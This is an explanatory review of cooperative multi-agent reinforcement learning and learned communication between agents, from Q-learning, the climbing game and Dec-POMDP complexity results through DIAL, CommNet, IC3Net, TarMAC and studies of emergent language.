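# Deep reinforcement learning and learned communication for cooperating AI agents

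## The problem of learning as a team, and the first attempts up to 2015

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several AI agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent here is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot's controller, a unit in a computer game, or a language model with access to tools. The agents usually receive a single score as a team. One line of research, deep reinforcement learning, uses large neural networks to learn the agents' behaviour. Another, learned communication, lets training shape the messages that agents send one another, whereas older systems relied on formats and rules that a programmer had fixed. Both lines grew rapidly in the mid-2010s, and by 2026 researchers were applying them to teams of language models. Researchers identified most of the difficulties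 that this work tries to overcome between 1993 and 2002, often by studying problems small enough to write on one page.

### Learning with one agent

At each step, a single agent in state s takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a new state s′. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, by which it chooses the next action from what it has observed. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. For example, if V(s) is 6 and Q(s, a) is 8, the advantage of action a is 2.

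Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook now in its version of September 2026, sorts the methods into two families. Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and then pick the best. The most famous of them, Q-learning, keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

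The maximum is taken over the actions a′ open to the agent in the new state, and α is the learning rate. If the entry is 4, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best action in the new state has a value of 5, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α at 0.1, the entry moves from 4 to 4.15. For one agent that sees the full state, the table converges to the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative.

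### What a team adds

The standard mathematical model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato writes it as ⟨I, S, {A_i}, T, R, {O_i}, O, H, γ⟩, with these parts:

- I is the set of agents, S the set of states, and A_i the set of actions open to agent i.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that state s turns into s′ when the agents take the joint action **a** = ⟨a_1, …, a_n⟩.
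- R(s, **a**) is the reward for that joint action.
- O_i is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations.
- H is the number of steps, and γ the discount factor.

Two features make this a team problem. All agents receive the same reward, so R has no subscript. Each agent's policy π_i also takes as input only h_i, the history of that agent's own actions and observations. A solution is a joint policy, made up of one π_i for each agent, and the best joint policy has the highest expected total reward from the start.

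Under partial observability, each agent sees only part of the situation. For example, two robots searching a building each know only the rooms they have entered themselves. Such agents need memory because their latest observation may fit many different situations. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history.

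A simpler obstacle is the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10, or 9,765,625, joint actions at every step. Ordinary Q-learning can treat the team as a single agent only when the team is small, because its table stores a value for every joint action in every state and becomes too large for any computer after a handful of agents.

The obvious way to avoid the exponential joint action space is to let every agent learn alone, treating its teammates as part of its environment. But that environment is non-stationary, meaning that it keeps changing, because the teammates are learning too. A robot may learn to wait at the door because its partner always comes through with the box, and then the partner learns a different route. The convergence guarantee for single-agent Q-learning no longer holds, and according to Amato, it is still an open question what assumptions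 would restore it for a team. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (October 2026), a recent paper on language models, gives the same two obstacles, the exponential joint action space and the changing environment, as the reasons why independent value-based learning is hard.

Finally, credit assignment means working out which agent or action earned the team's reward. Suppose each member of a team makes a choice that adds either 0 or 1 to the shared score, with equal probability. On a team of two, an agent can find out fairly quickly which of its choices adds the point. On a team of a hundred, the other ninety-nine choices typically move the score about 5 points above or below its average, so the effect of the agent's own choice is hard to detect. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *Is multiagent deep reinforcement learning the answer or the question?*, report a related formal result that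 the probability of a policy-gradient step going in the right direction falls exponentially as the team grows. The best-known deep-learning remedies date from 2017 or later.

### The climbing game

Learning as a team can go wrong even with two agents, one state and nothing hidden. Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, where two agents repeatedly play games defined by payoff tables they don't know in advance. They compared independent learners, which keep one value for each of their own actions, with joint-action learners. A joint-action learner keeps a value for every pair of actions and weights those values by how often it has seen its partner choose each action.

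In an easy game, where matching choices earn 10 and mismatched choices earn nothing, both kinds soon learned to match. The joint-action learners were slightly ahead. Then came the climbing game, in which both agents receive the number in the cell where their choices meet:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Middle** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

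The best pair of actions is top and left, worth 11. But both agents start by acting more or less at random, and with a random partner the row agent averages −6.3 for top, −5.7 for middle and 1.7 for bottom. The column agent averages −6.3 for left, −7.7 for centre and 3.7 for right. Both therefore drift to the safe pair, bottom and right, and receive 5.

They do not stay there, because while the column agent keeps choosing right, the row agent's occasional experiments show that middle gives 6 and bottom only 5. The row agent moves to middle. The column agent then discovers that centre gives 7 against middle, and switches to centre. They stop improving at 7 because middle and centre form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing alone. A row agent that tries top against centre gets −30, and so does a column agent that tries left against middle. They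 can reach 11 only by switching to top and left at the same time. If the column agent divides its choices between left and centre, top becomes the row agent's best choice only when left comes up more than 73 per cent of the time. Below that, bottom is better than top because it always gives 0, while top gives a negative average. Agents experiment less as training goes on, so left practically never comes up often enough.

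Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner almost surely reach some equilibrium if their exploration fades in the right way, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it is the best one. Joint-action learners fail here even though they end up with the whole payoff table in memory, because they rate each action by its average payoff against the partner's past choices, and the average for top is still very low.

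One remedy is optimism, or giving extra weight to an action's best possible outcome. Claus and Boutilier tested this on a related game with two excellent pairs of actions each worth 10, a safe pair worth 2, and a penalty when the agents chose actions from different excellent pairs. Ordinary joint-action learners sometimes settled on the safe pair. Learners that judged each action only by its best outcome did badly because they had no way to agree on which excellent pair to play. Learners that weighted the best outcome by how likely the partner was to make the matching move found an excellent pair every time.

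Amato explains that independent learners can also be optimistic. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, an agent raises an action's value after a good result and ignores bad results, assuming that its partner probably caused them. In the climbing game, the row agent would value its three actions at 11, 7 and 5, the column agent would value its own at 11, 7 and 6, and both would choose the action valued at 11 without seeing the other's move. When rewards are random, however, this method overestimates some actions. It would value an action at 20 even if that action yielded 20 only once in a hundred tries and lost 1 otherwise. Hysteretic Q-learning, from 2007, is a compromise that uses a larger learning rate when results are better than expected and a smaller one when they are worse. It performs well in a range of problems but has not been proven to find the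 best joint policy. Amato knows of no multi-agent learning algorithm with such a proof for partially observable problems.

### Sharing what one agent has seen

None of these agents communicate with each other. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) had already asked what agents could gain by communicating. In Tan's experiments, hunters chase randomly moving prey across a grid. Each hunter sees only the cells within a certain distance and learns by Q-learning. Tan measured success by the average number of steps to a catch.

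Tan first gave a single hunter a scout that moved at random and could not catch prey, but reported its moves and sightings at every step. The hunter needed fewer steps to catch the prey, and the gain grew with the scout's range of sight. Tan then had two hunters scout for each other. When the hunters could see far, pairs that shared their sightings did better than pairs that did not. With the shortest range of sight, sharing made training worse, because a hunter could not keep the prey in view long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

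Tan also had two hunters share experience by using a single policy, averaging their policies at intervals, or replaying each other's successful chases. Each method sped up learning but did not change the final level of performance, which hunters that learned alone reached later. Learning was fastest when hunters replayed the chases of an expert hunter.

In a third set of experiments, two hunters had to close in on the prey together to catch it. Hunters that could sense their partners, or that passed on their sightings, started more slowly but eventually reached a level that independent hunters never did. But an agent that keeps track of its partners has far more situations to learn about, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of partners. These were tiny worlds with one or two hunters, so the sizes of the effects mean little today. The pattern is more interesting, especially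 the finding that extra information can hurt. In every experiment, Tan decided what the hunters would send and when, and they learned only how to use it.

### How hard the problem is in principle

A team might struggle because its learning method is poor or because the problem itself is hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) separated these causes by leaving out learning in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper from 2000. The planner has a complete model of the team and its world, and must determine whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward within a given number of steps.

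For a single agent that sees the full state, this question is P-complete, so a computer can answer it in time polynomial in the size of the model. For a single agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, and the exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For a team of two or more agents, each with its own partial view, it is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a nondeterministic computer, which can guess a solution and then check it, can solve in exponential time. P and NEXP are proven to differ, so no polynomial-time method can exist for teams. Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact method to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

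Counting possible policies, as Amato does, shows how large the problem is. An agent that sees the full state must choose an action for each state, so with ten states and two actions it has 1,024 possible policies. An agent with a partial view must choose an action for each observation history. With the same two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 31 histories over five steps, which gives 2^31, or about 2.1 billion, policies. Two such agents have about 4.6 billion billion joint policies. Over ten steps, the number of policies for a single agent has 308 digits.

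A single agent with a partial view also faces a huge count, but it can plan for each history separately. A team member cannot, because its partner does not know which history has occurred and must allow for all of them. The proof by Bernstein and colleagues relies on this difference. It uses a huge square floor, a set of tile types, and rules about which tiles may lie side by side. Two positions on the floor are drawn at random, and each agent learns only one of them and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, for instance because the positions are neighbours and the tiles clash. Since neither agent knows the other's position, the team can be sure of never losing a point only if it has agreed on a valid tiling of the entire floor beforehand. Planning for the team is therefore at least as hard as the tiling problem, which is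 NEXP-complete.

This is a worst-case result, and some teams face an easier problem. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem becomes NP-complete, a much lower complexity class, if the agents do not influence one another's surroundings or observations and can jointly work out the full state. Two robots pushing the same box do not meet that condition. The worst-case result also concerns exact solutions, so it does not rule out methods that find good joint policies without guaranteeing the best one. Practically all learning methods are of this kind.

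### What free communication would change

The 2002 paper *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds a round of messages to each step. The agents observe, send messages, read what the others have sent, and only then act. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, and all the agents know this. The team's reward may include a penalty for sending messages.

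When sending messages carries no penalty, no way of communicating earns a team more than sharing every observation. Members who share everything can work out which messages any other team would have sent, even if that team sent only summaries, lied or stayed silent. They can then act as that team would have acted, so they earn at least as much. Since they all hold the same history, their problem is the same as that of a single agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions.

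The complexity classes fall accordingly. Pynadath and Tambe arrive at the following results for finding the best policies:

| | Each agent sees the full state | The agents see it between them | Even together they see only part | The agents see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| **Messages that may cost something** | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| **Free messages** | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

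The gain from communication is enormous in theory and somewhat smaller in practice. Even if messages used no time or bandwidth, they would not reduce the number of joint actions, so ten agents with five actions each would still face almost ten million of them per step. Messages rarely meet that condition, because robots have limited bandwidth and an agent does nothing else while it reads or writes. The middle row of the table shows that when messages use such resources, the team's problem is in the same class as that of a team that cannot communicate at all. Part of the difficulty is deciding when a message is worth the time and bandwidth it uses.

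Designers of the time used rules of thumb to decide when agents should communicate. In STEAM, a teamwork system that Tambe published in 1997, an agent announces that the team has reached its goal only if τ · C_mt > C_c. Here τ is the probability that some teammates would otherwise carry on without noticing, C_mt is the cost of that confusion, and C_c is the cost of the message. If the probability is 20 per cent and the confusion costs 10, the agent makes the announcement only if the message costs less than 2. Pynadath and Tambe checked the rule against their model and found that it made agents communicate too much in a significant range of situations.

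### Languages by design and languages that arise

Sharing everything also requires the receiver to understand the message. In the 1990s engineers wrote languages for this purpose by hand. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of an American research programme early in the decade. Each KQML message puts its content inside a wrapper that names the sender and receiver, the language and vocabulary of the content, and the kind of act the message performs, such as asking, telling or subscribing to updates. FIPA-ACL, from a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, kept much of this layout and gave each act a formal meaning. For example, an agent may "inform" another of a fact only if it believes the fact and intends the other to believe it.

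Such languages let programs from different makers work together, as intended. They are limited as a basis for learning because somebody has to foresee every kind of thing that will be worth saying. Their formal meanings are also a problem, because no program can look inside another to check its beliefs. Researchers on learning mostly avoided these languages, and Tan expressly left questions of communication language aside.

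In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis described signalling games, which model how a code could arise without a designer. A sender sees which of two equally likely situations holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two actions. Each situation has one right action, and both players win if the receiver picks it. The signals mean nothing at first. The sender has four possible rules for turning situations into signals, and the receiver has four for turning signals into actions, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs always win, two always lose, and the other twelve win half the time. The two winning pairs are opposite codes that work equally well, so a signal's meaning depends entirely on how the players have come to use it.

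This is a Dec-POMDP with a very small team, a shared reward, a receiver that sees too little and a channel for messages. Trial and error can therefore find a code in principle, but it can also get stuck, much as in the climbing game. If the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always takes the same action, the team wins half the time and neither player can improve on that alone. To escape, one player has to start using the signals before the other does, without any immediate gain.

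### Why the work went in two directions

Up to the early 2010s, most of these methods used tables with one entry for each state or history, which do not work when the input is a camera image. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues write that neural networks help because they apply what they learn in one state to similar states, and because they learn which features of the input matter, which programmers used to pick by hand. The breakthrough was the deep Q-network of 2015, which replaced the table with a network that took in the last four frames of a video game and output a value for every action. It learned from random samples of stored experience and used an older copy of itself to compute the targets, because training was unstable otherwise. In the same year, Hausknecht and Stone added a recurrent layer, which keeps a running summary of what the network has seen so far.

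This made large inputs manageable for teams, but it made learning alongside changing teammates harder, because stored experience records how they used to behave and goes stale as they learn. An agent's memory can also hold only what that agent has observed, so no network, however large, can recover a fact that only a teammate saw and that left no trace in the agent's own observations. A message can supply that fact, which is the reason to work on both deep reinforcement learning and learned communication. The first deep networks that learned their own signals followed in 2016. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) places these seminal systems in cooperative games with partial observability.

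Whether deep reinforcement learning and learned communication are the field's two main directions is a matter of judgement. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of how well language models work together, comes close to describing them that way. It says that reinforcement learning made coordination something agents could learn, that deep learning built on this, and that a large body of research on emergent communication grew out of the result. Surveys divide the field differently. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues identify four groups of work: studies of the behaviour that emerges when agents using single-agent algorithms share an environment, learning to communicate, learning to cooperate through actions alone, and modelling other agents (reasoning about what they will do). *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists five approaches, including learning to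 communicate. Amato organises the field by how much information agents share during training and during action, and puts communication in a chapter of other topics.

Pairing deep reinforcement learning with learned communication still has some merit. Of the four groups in the 2018 survey, learning to cooperate and learning to communicate are the two that set out to make a team better. The studies of emergent behaviour mostly observe what existing algorithms do, and much of that work concerns rivals. The two directions overlap, though, because deep reinforcement learning is also the usual way to train the messages. Researchers train what agents do and what agents tell each other with largely the same tools. The most serious omission is modelling other agents. An agent that can predict its partner has less need of messages, and when the partner is unfamiliar or has different interests, prediction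 may be all the agent has.

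## Agents that invent their own signals, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 researchers began giving agents a communication channel with no predefined messages and letting them learn what to send through training. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) had every agent choose, at each step, an action that changes the environment and a message that only its teammates observe. A message can raise the team's shared reward only by influencing what its receivers do.

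Agents rarely find a code by trial and error under these conditions. As in Lewis's signalling game, a useful message brings no reward until the receiver has learned how to act on it, so the sender learns to stop sending it. Foerster and colleagues proposed two methods that differ in how much the sender learns when a message fails.

### Messages as actions and messages as connections

The simpler method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as another action. Each agent has a recurrent deep Q-network that takes in the agent's observation, the messages that have just arrived, and the agent's own last action and message. The network outputs a Q-value for every environment action and every possible message, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values. Because the network rates actions and messages separately, it needs only 20 outputs for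 four actions and sixteen messages, instead of the 64 needed to rate every combination. The team's reward is then used to update both Q-values, as in ordinary Q-learning. Foerster and colleagues had to disable experience replay because stored experience becomes outdated as the other agents learn and change their behavior.

The other method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), relies on backpropagation, the standard procedure for training a neural network. Backpropagation starts from an error in the output and works out, layer by layer, how to change each number inside the network to reduce it. During training, DIAL replaces the message with a real number, say 1.7, that passes directly from the sender's network into the receiver's, joining the two into one large network. When the receiver misjudges the value of an action, backpropagation computes whether a slightly higher or lower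 number would have reduced the error and carries that correction back into the sender's network. The sender therefore learns in which direction to change its message, whereas a RIAL sender learns only whether the team did well after it sent one.

Once training ends, the agents may send only bits, so DIAL turns every number above zero into a 1 and every other number into a 0. During training, however, the agents send real numbers and can learn to put a great deal of information in the decimals, which the rounding would then destroy. Foerster and colleagues therefore added random noise to each message during training and squeezed the result into the range between 0 and 1. The noise hides small differences, so the agents learn to send numbers far above or below zero, which remain distinct after rounding. The noise was essential for good performance, and without it the numbers bunched in the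 middle.

DIAL is an early example of centralised training with decentralised execution. Training may use connections between the agents, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations and the bits it receives. This suits a team of robots that learns in a simulator, but not agents that must learn to communicate with a person or another company's robot, because no error signal can flow back through that person or robot.

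A small example from the paper shows why the extra feedback matters. A sender sees a random bit, the receiver sees another random bit and chooses a third, and the team gets +1 if the three add up to an even number and −1 otherwise. Until the agents share a code, every message leads to +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so both messages average zero and a RIAL sender has nothing to learn from. DIAL's corrections depend on what the receiver saw and did in each round, so they do not cancel out.

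### The prisoners and the light bulb

Foerster and colleagues mainly tested their agents on an old riddle. Each day a warden picks one of n prisoners at random and takes him to a room with a light. The prisoner sees whether the light is on, may switch it, and may announce that every prisoner has been in the room. The team gets 1 if the announcement is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if nobody makes it before time runs out. The light is a one-bit message that only the next visitor can read. The prisoners have 4n − 6 days, which is six days for three prisoners and ten for four. Over ten days, a single prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies.

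They trained two versions each of RIAL and DIAL, one with a separate network for each prisoner and one in which all prisoners used copies of the same network. With three prisoners, all four versions found an optimal policy within 5,000 games and did much better than prisoners without a light. DIAL with a shared network learned fastest, and its signaling code was simple enough for people to understand. From the third day on, the light shows whether one or two prisoners have visited so far, so a first-time visitor who finds the setting for two knows that he is the third and announces that everyone has visited.

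With four prisoners, DIAL with a common network again did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than prisoners without a light. Sharing a network spares agents much of the work of arriving at the same code independently. This helped at least as much as passing errors between agents, since DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a common one.

The gap between the methods was wider in a game with pictures of handwritten digits. Each of two agents saw one digit and had to name the other agent's digit after they exchanged one bit per step for four steps. Four bits can distinguish sixteen cases, enough for ten digits. The DIAL agents invented a binary code for the digits, but the RIAL agents failed to learn the task.

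### Averaging what everyone knows

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, also sent errors back through the channel, but they dropped the requirement that messages end up as bits. In their system, CommNet, an agent's message is its hidden state, the list of numbers in which its network summarises what it has taken in. Each agent j receives the average of the others' hidden states,

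c_j = (1 / (J − 1)) · Σ h_j′,

where J is the number of agents and the sum runs over all agents j′ other than j. The network combines c_j with the agent's own hidden state h_j to produce a new hidden state, and usually repeats the exchange once before the agent acts. If the first number in two teammates' hidden states is 0.2 and 0.8, the agent receives 0.5. An average has the same length however many agents contribute to it, so agents can join or leave at any time.

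One test drew five agents at random from a pool of 500. Each agent started with only its own identity number and had to pull one of five levers. The score was the share of levers that at least one agent pulled. CommNet scored 0.94, and agents without communication scored 0.59. The second figure is a weak baseline, since pulling levers at random would score about 0.67, but 0.94 is far above both. The CommNet agents evidently shared their identity numbers and used them to choose different levers.

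The more influential test was a road junction that up to ten cars must cross without colliding. Each car sees only the cells next to it and can drive or brake. A game counts as a failure if any cars collide within 40 steps. With the best type of network, independent cars failed in 9.4 per cent of games, cars that sent discrete symbols in 8.4 per cent, and cars using CommNet in 1.6 per cent. The gain was much smaller on a harder map with four connected junctions and up to twenty cars, where CommNet failed in 22.5 per cent of games and independent cars in 26.9 per cent.

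Some of the messages could be interpreted. Most were close to zero, as if the cars were silent, and the rest fell into clusters. In runs with two cars, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that some clusters appeared only when the sender was at a particular spot and the other car braked where the two might collide. Sparse messages make sense with this design because each car receives an average, which does not show who sent what. If twenty cars report at once, the one report that matters to a given car makes up about a twentieth of what it receives.

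### When to speak and whom to address

*Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, which adds a gate to CommNet so that agents can stay silent. At each step every agent chooses 1 or 0, and its hidden state is included in the average shared with other agents only if it chose 1. Backpropagation cannot train this all-or-nothing choice, so IC3Net learns it from reward by policy gradient. IC3Net also rewards each agent for its own results, whereas CommNet gives every agent the team's average reward.

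They tested IC3Net with predators searching a grid for a prey that does not move. With three predators on a 5 × 5 grid, IC3Net and CommNet took almost the same number of steps, 8.9 and 9.1. With ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid, IC3Net took 52.4 steps on average and CommNet 76.5. CommNet did no better than predators that could not communicate, which took 75.0 steps when each had its own reward.

This result can't be credited to the gate alone, because the experiment changed the gate and the rewards together. Another result in the same paper suggests that the rewards accounted for much of the difference. On a medium-sized road junction where the cars could see nothing around them, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3 per cent of games and CommNet in 54.3 per cent, even though Singh and colleagues had fixed IC3Net's gate open. They did so because agents with fully common interests learned to communicate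 almost all the time anyway. The gate made the clearest difference when interests diverged. Predators that competed for the prey stopped transmitting once they had reached it, and a prey that could also send messages learned to keep quiet.

Choosing whom to address takes a different mechanism. A team of rescue robots may include a firefighter and a bomb disposal robot, and only the firefighter needs to hear about smoke in the kitchen. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, split each message into a signature k, which describes the kind of agent the message is for, and a value v, which holds the content. Each receiver produces a query q, which describes what it needs. The system multiplies q and k entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a high score when they match. It then converts the scores into weights α that add up to 1, and the receiver gets the weighted sum

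c_j = Σ α_ji v_i.

If two messages have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. This is the attention mechanism that language models use, applied between agents. The agents learn from the task reward what to put in a signature. In one game where agents had to find coloured shapes, an agent looking for blue began to attend to a teammate just as that teammate passed something blue.

On the hard road map with four junctions, cars succeeded in 74.1 per cent of games without communication and 78.9 per cent with CommNet. TarMAC reached 84.6 per cent, and 97.1 per cent when the cars exchanged messages twice before each action. The second exchange therefore added 12.5 points. Addressing the messages added only 5.7, and the two success rates behind this smaller gain each had a standard error of more than three points. Shrinking the content of each message to a single number barely reduced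 success, so being able to reply mattered more for this task than the size of the message.

The two ideas also work together. When Das and colleagues added their addressing to IC3Net, the ten predators on the large grid needed 41.7 steps, or 35.6 with two exchanges. In a more realistic test, four agents searched for a fireplace in simulated houses, each seeing only through its own camera. TarMAC succeeded in 68.9 per cent of attempts, a modest gain over the 62.1 per cent for agents without communication, but its average search took 82.5 steps compared with their 186.5.

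TarMAC saves no bandwidth, because every agent still broadcasts everything and the receivers do the selecting. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes several systems built for narrow channels. SchedNet limits how many agents can transmit at each step. ETCNet penalises agents for transmitting often. TMC blocks messages that resemble ones the agent has recently sent, and receivers fill the gaps with old messages they have stored. These systems use learned or tuned rules to decide whether a message is worth sending, whereas STEAM used a formula.

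### What the signals mean

Agents may develop a code that works for them but means nothing to people. Researchers studied this in referential games, where the agents' only task is to communicate. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, showed two photographs to a sender and a receiver and told only the sender which was the target. The sender transmitted one symbol from a set of 10 or 100, the receiver picked a photograph, and both won if it was the target. The photographs showed 463 kinds of object, including cats and cars.

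After 50,000 games the pairs of agents won 99 or 100 per cent of the time. The simpler of two sender designs did this with just two symbols, which roughly separated living things from everything else. That distinction was enough to tell most random pairs of objects apart, and the reward did not favour a richer vocabulary. The other design used up to 58 symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether symbols matched human categories such as mammals or weapons by grouping the objects by symbol and counting how many belonged to the main category in their group. The best figure was 46 per cent, 27 points above chance, so the symbols were somewhat related to human concepts, but too loosely for anyone to use them as words.

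They then had the sender alternate between the game and a second task, naming objects with ordinary English labels. The agents still won, and the share of objects in the main category rose to 70 per cent. A follow-up used new photographs, most of which showed nothing the sender had a label for. People who saw the sender's word guessed the right picture 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For example, all ten people understood the sender when it used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea.

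Several papers of the time reported codes that looked much more like language, with separate symbols for separate properties. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, asked under what conditions such a code emerges. In their game, an answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner, which cannot see the object, is told which two of its properties to find out. Each speaks twice, one symbol at a time, and then the questioner guesses the two properties. They trained the pair on 80 per cent of the objects and tested it on the rest. A code with a symbol for "blue" and a symbol for "square" should work for a blue square that was not used in training.

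| Symbols for questioner / answerer | Answerer remembers earlier turns | Both properties right, familiar objects | Both properties right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 / 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 / 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When the two agents had 64 symbols each, the answerer ignored the questions and gave every object its own code, so it had no way to describe a new object. Kottur and colleagues then limited the agents to three questions and twelve answers, enough for one question per property and one answer per value. The answerer instead used its two turns together to number the sixteen possible pairs of values, so its second symbol meant nothing without the first. The symbols acquired stable meanings only when the researchers also cut the answers to four and erased the answerer's memory between turns. The questioner then used one symbol to ask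 for the colour and another to ask for the shape, and the same answer always meant blue in reply to the colour question.

The test set held only about thirteen objects, so the exact percentages matter little. The perfect scores on familiar objects matter more, because all three codes earned the full training reward and training therefore did not favor the one a person could learn. Structure appeared when the designers made every other solution impossible, which took considerable insight into a very small game. It is hard to see how anyone would find the right restrictions for a team of robots in a building.

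### Testing whether a message matters

Agents may also send messages that look meaningful but that no other agent acts on. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages vary with what it sees or does, and positive listening if messages from others change what it does. Communication requires both, but most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

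Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on payoff tables like the climbing game's, except that each agent had its own payoffs and the numbers changed every round. The agents exchanged symbols before acting, and one agent seemed to announce its next move. On a measure of how much a message reveals about the sender's next action, where 0 means it reveals nothing, the agents scored 0.202 in the smallest games. Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. These agents scored 0.198, even though their messages could have no effect.

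The apparent announcements were a side effect of the network's design. The same layers produced both the action and the message, and those layers sorted situations by which action to take, so the message varied with the action. When a separate network produced the messages, the score fell to 0.028. The receivers also had little reason to listen, because both agents could see the payoff tables and predict each other's moves almost as well without the messages.

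To test whether an agent listens, one has to change the incoming message while holding the situation fixed, and see whether the agent's choice of action changes. Lowe and colleagues call their version of this test the causal influence of communication. In 89.3 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest, changing the message made practically no difference. Blocking a trained team's messages is a less reliable test. Neural networks often fail on inputs that were absent from their training, so a team may do worse without messages even if those messages held no information.

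A weaker alternative is to predict an agent's actions from the messages it has received. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried this in a predator–prey game and found that messages made of bits predicted actions nearly as well as messages made of real numbers. This is encouraging for narrow channels, but a good prediction does not prove that the message caused the action, because two predators that see the same prey will act alike whether or not they communicate.

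Most of the results above meet these standards reasonably well. In a referential game, the receiver cannot beat chance without using the symbol, and prisoners with a light do better than prisoners without one. Lowe and colleagues accept this kind of gain from training with a channel, compared with training without one, as sufficient evidence that agents communicate. Comparisons between two communicating systems are less reliable, because a higher score may come from better actions rather than better messages, as the road junction results for IC3Net illustrate.

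### What this line left open

All these codes are private. They develop between particular agents during a particular training run, so neither people nor agents from other runs can use them. Even two agents trained together may not share a language. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, points out that an agent may give a symbol one meaning when sending and another when receiving, in which case the agents use a different code for each role. Private codes also make it hard to check what a team is doing or to find the fault when it fails.

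These experiments used small teams and toy tasks. Zhu and colleagues note that RIAL, DIAL and CommNet were tested with few agents, and the largest team in any experiment described here was twenty cars on a grid. Learning was also slow. CommNet played about 8.6 million games to learn its traffic junction task.

Recent work in which agents still invent their signals from scratch has not moved far beyond these earlier results. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) lists the same weaknesses: the codes take a lot of experience to learn, break easily and are hard to interpret. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) used transformers, the type of network behind language models, for a speaker and a listener in a rescue game that lasted about three steps. The average number of survivors saved rose from 0.34 to 0.65, but only from 0.32 to 0.39 with a single obstacle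 in the way.

Interpretation has become less laborious. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) describe a program that searches for the meaning of symbols. It collects all the messages about images with some property, such as a circle on the left, and finds the positions where the symbol never changes. It then discards positions that are constant in every message, since those cannot distinguish anything. The remaining pattern probably refers to the property. The program found such patterns for simple drawings and for cropped photographs, though the agents were playing a referential game with only one speaker and one listener at a time.

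The more promising route is to start from a human language, as Lazaridou and colleagues did with their labels. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) taught agents to communicate in a small fragment of English. In their predator–prey game, a hand-written program describes where the visible prey are, using words such as "North" and "East". The agents simultaneously learn to produce these descriptions from their own observations, to match descriptions with observations, and to catch the prey. They outperformed three kinds of agents with invented codes, including one trained to bring its messages closer in meaning to the English descriptions. They also coped better with new partners that had learned the same words.

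Learning to describe a scene seems to help the agents independently of the messages, because it teaches their networks which features matter. But for each task, someone has to decide which things need words and write the program that describes them. KQML and its relatives have the same limitation, though it is milder here because the agents still learn for themselves how to act on the messages they receive.

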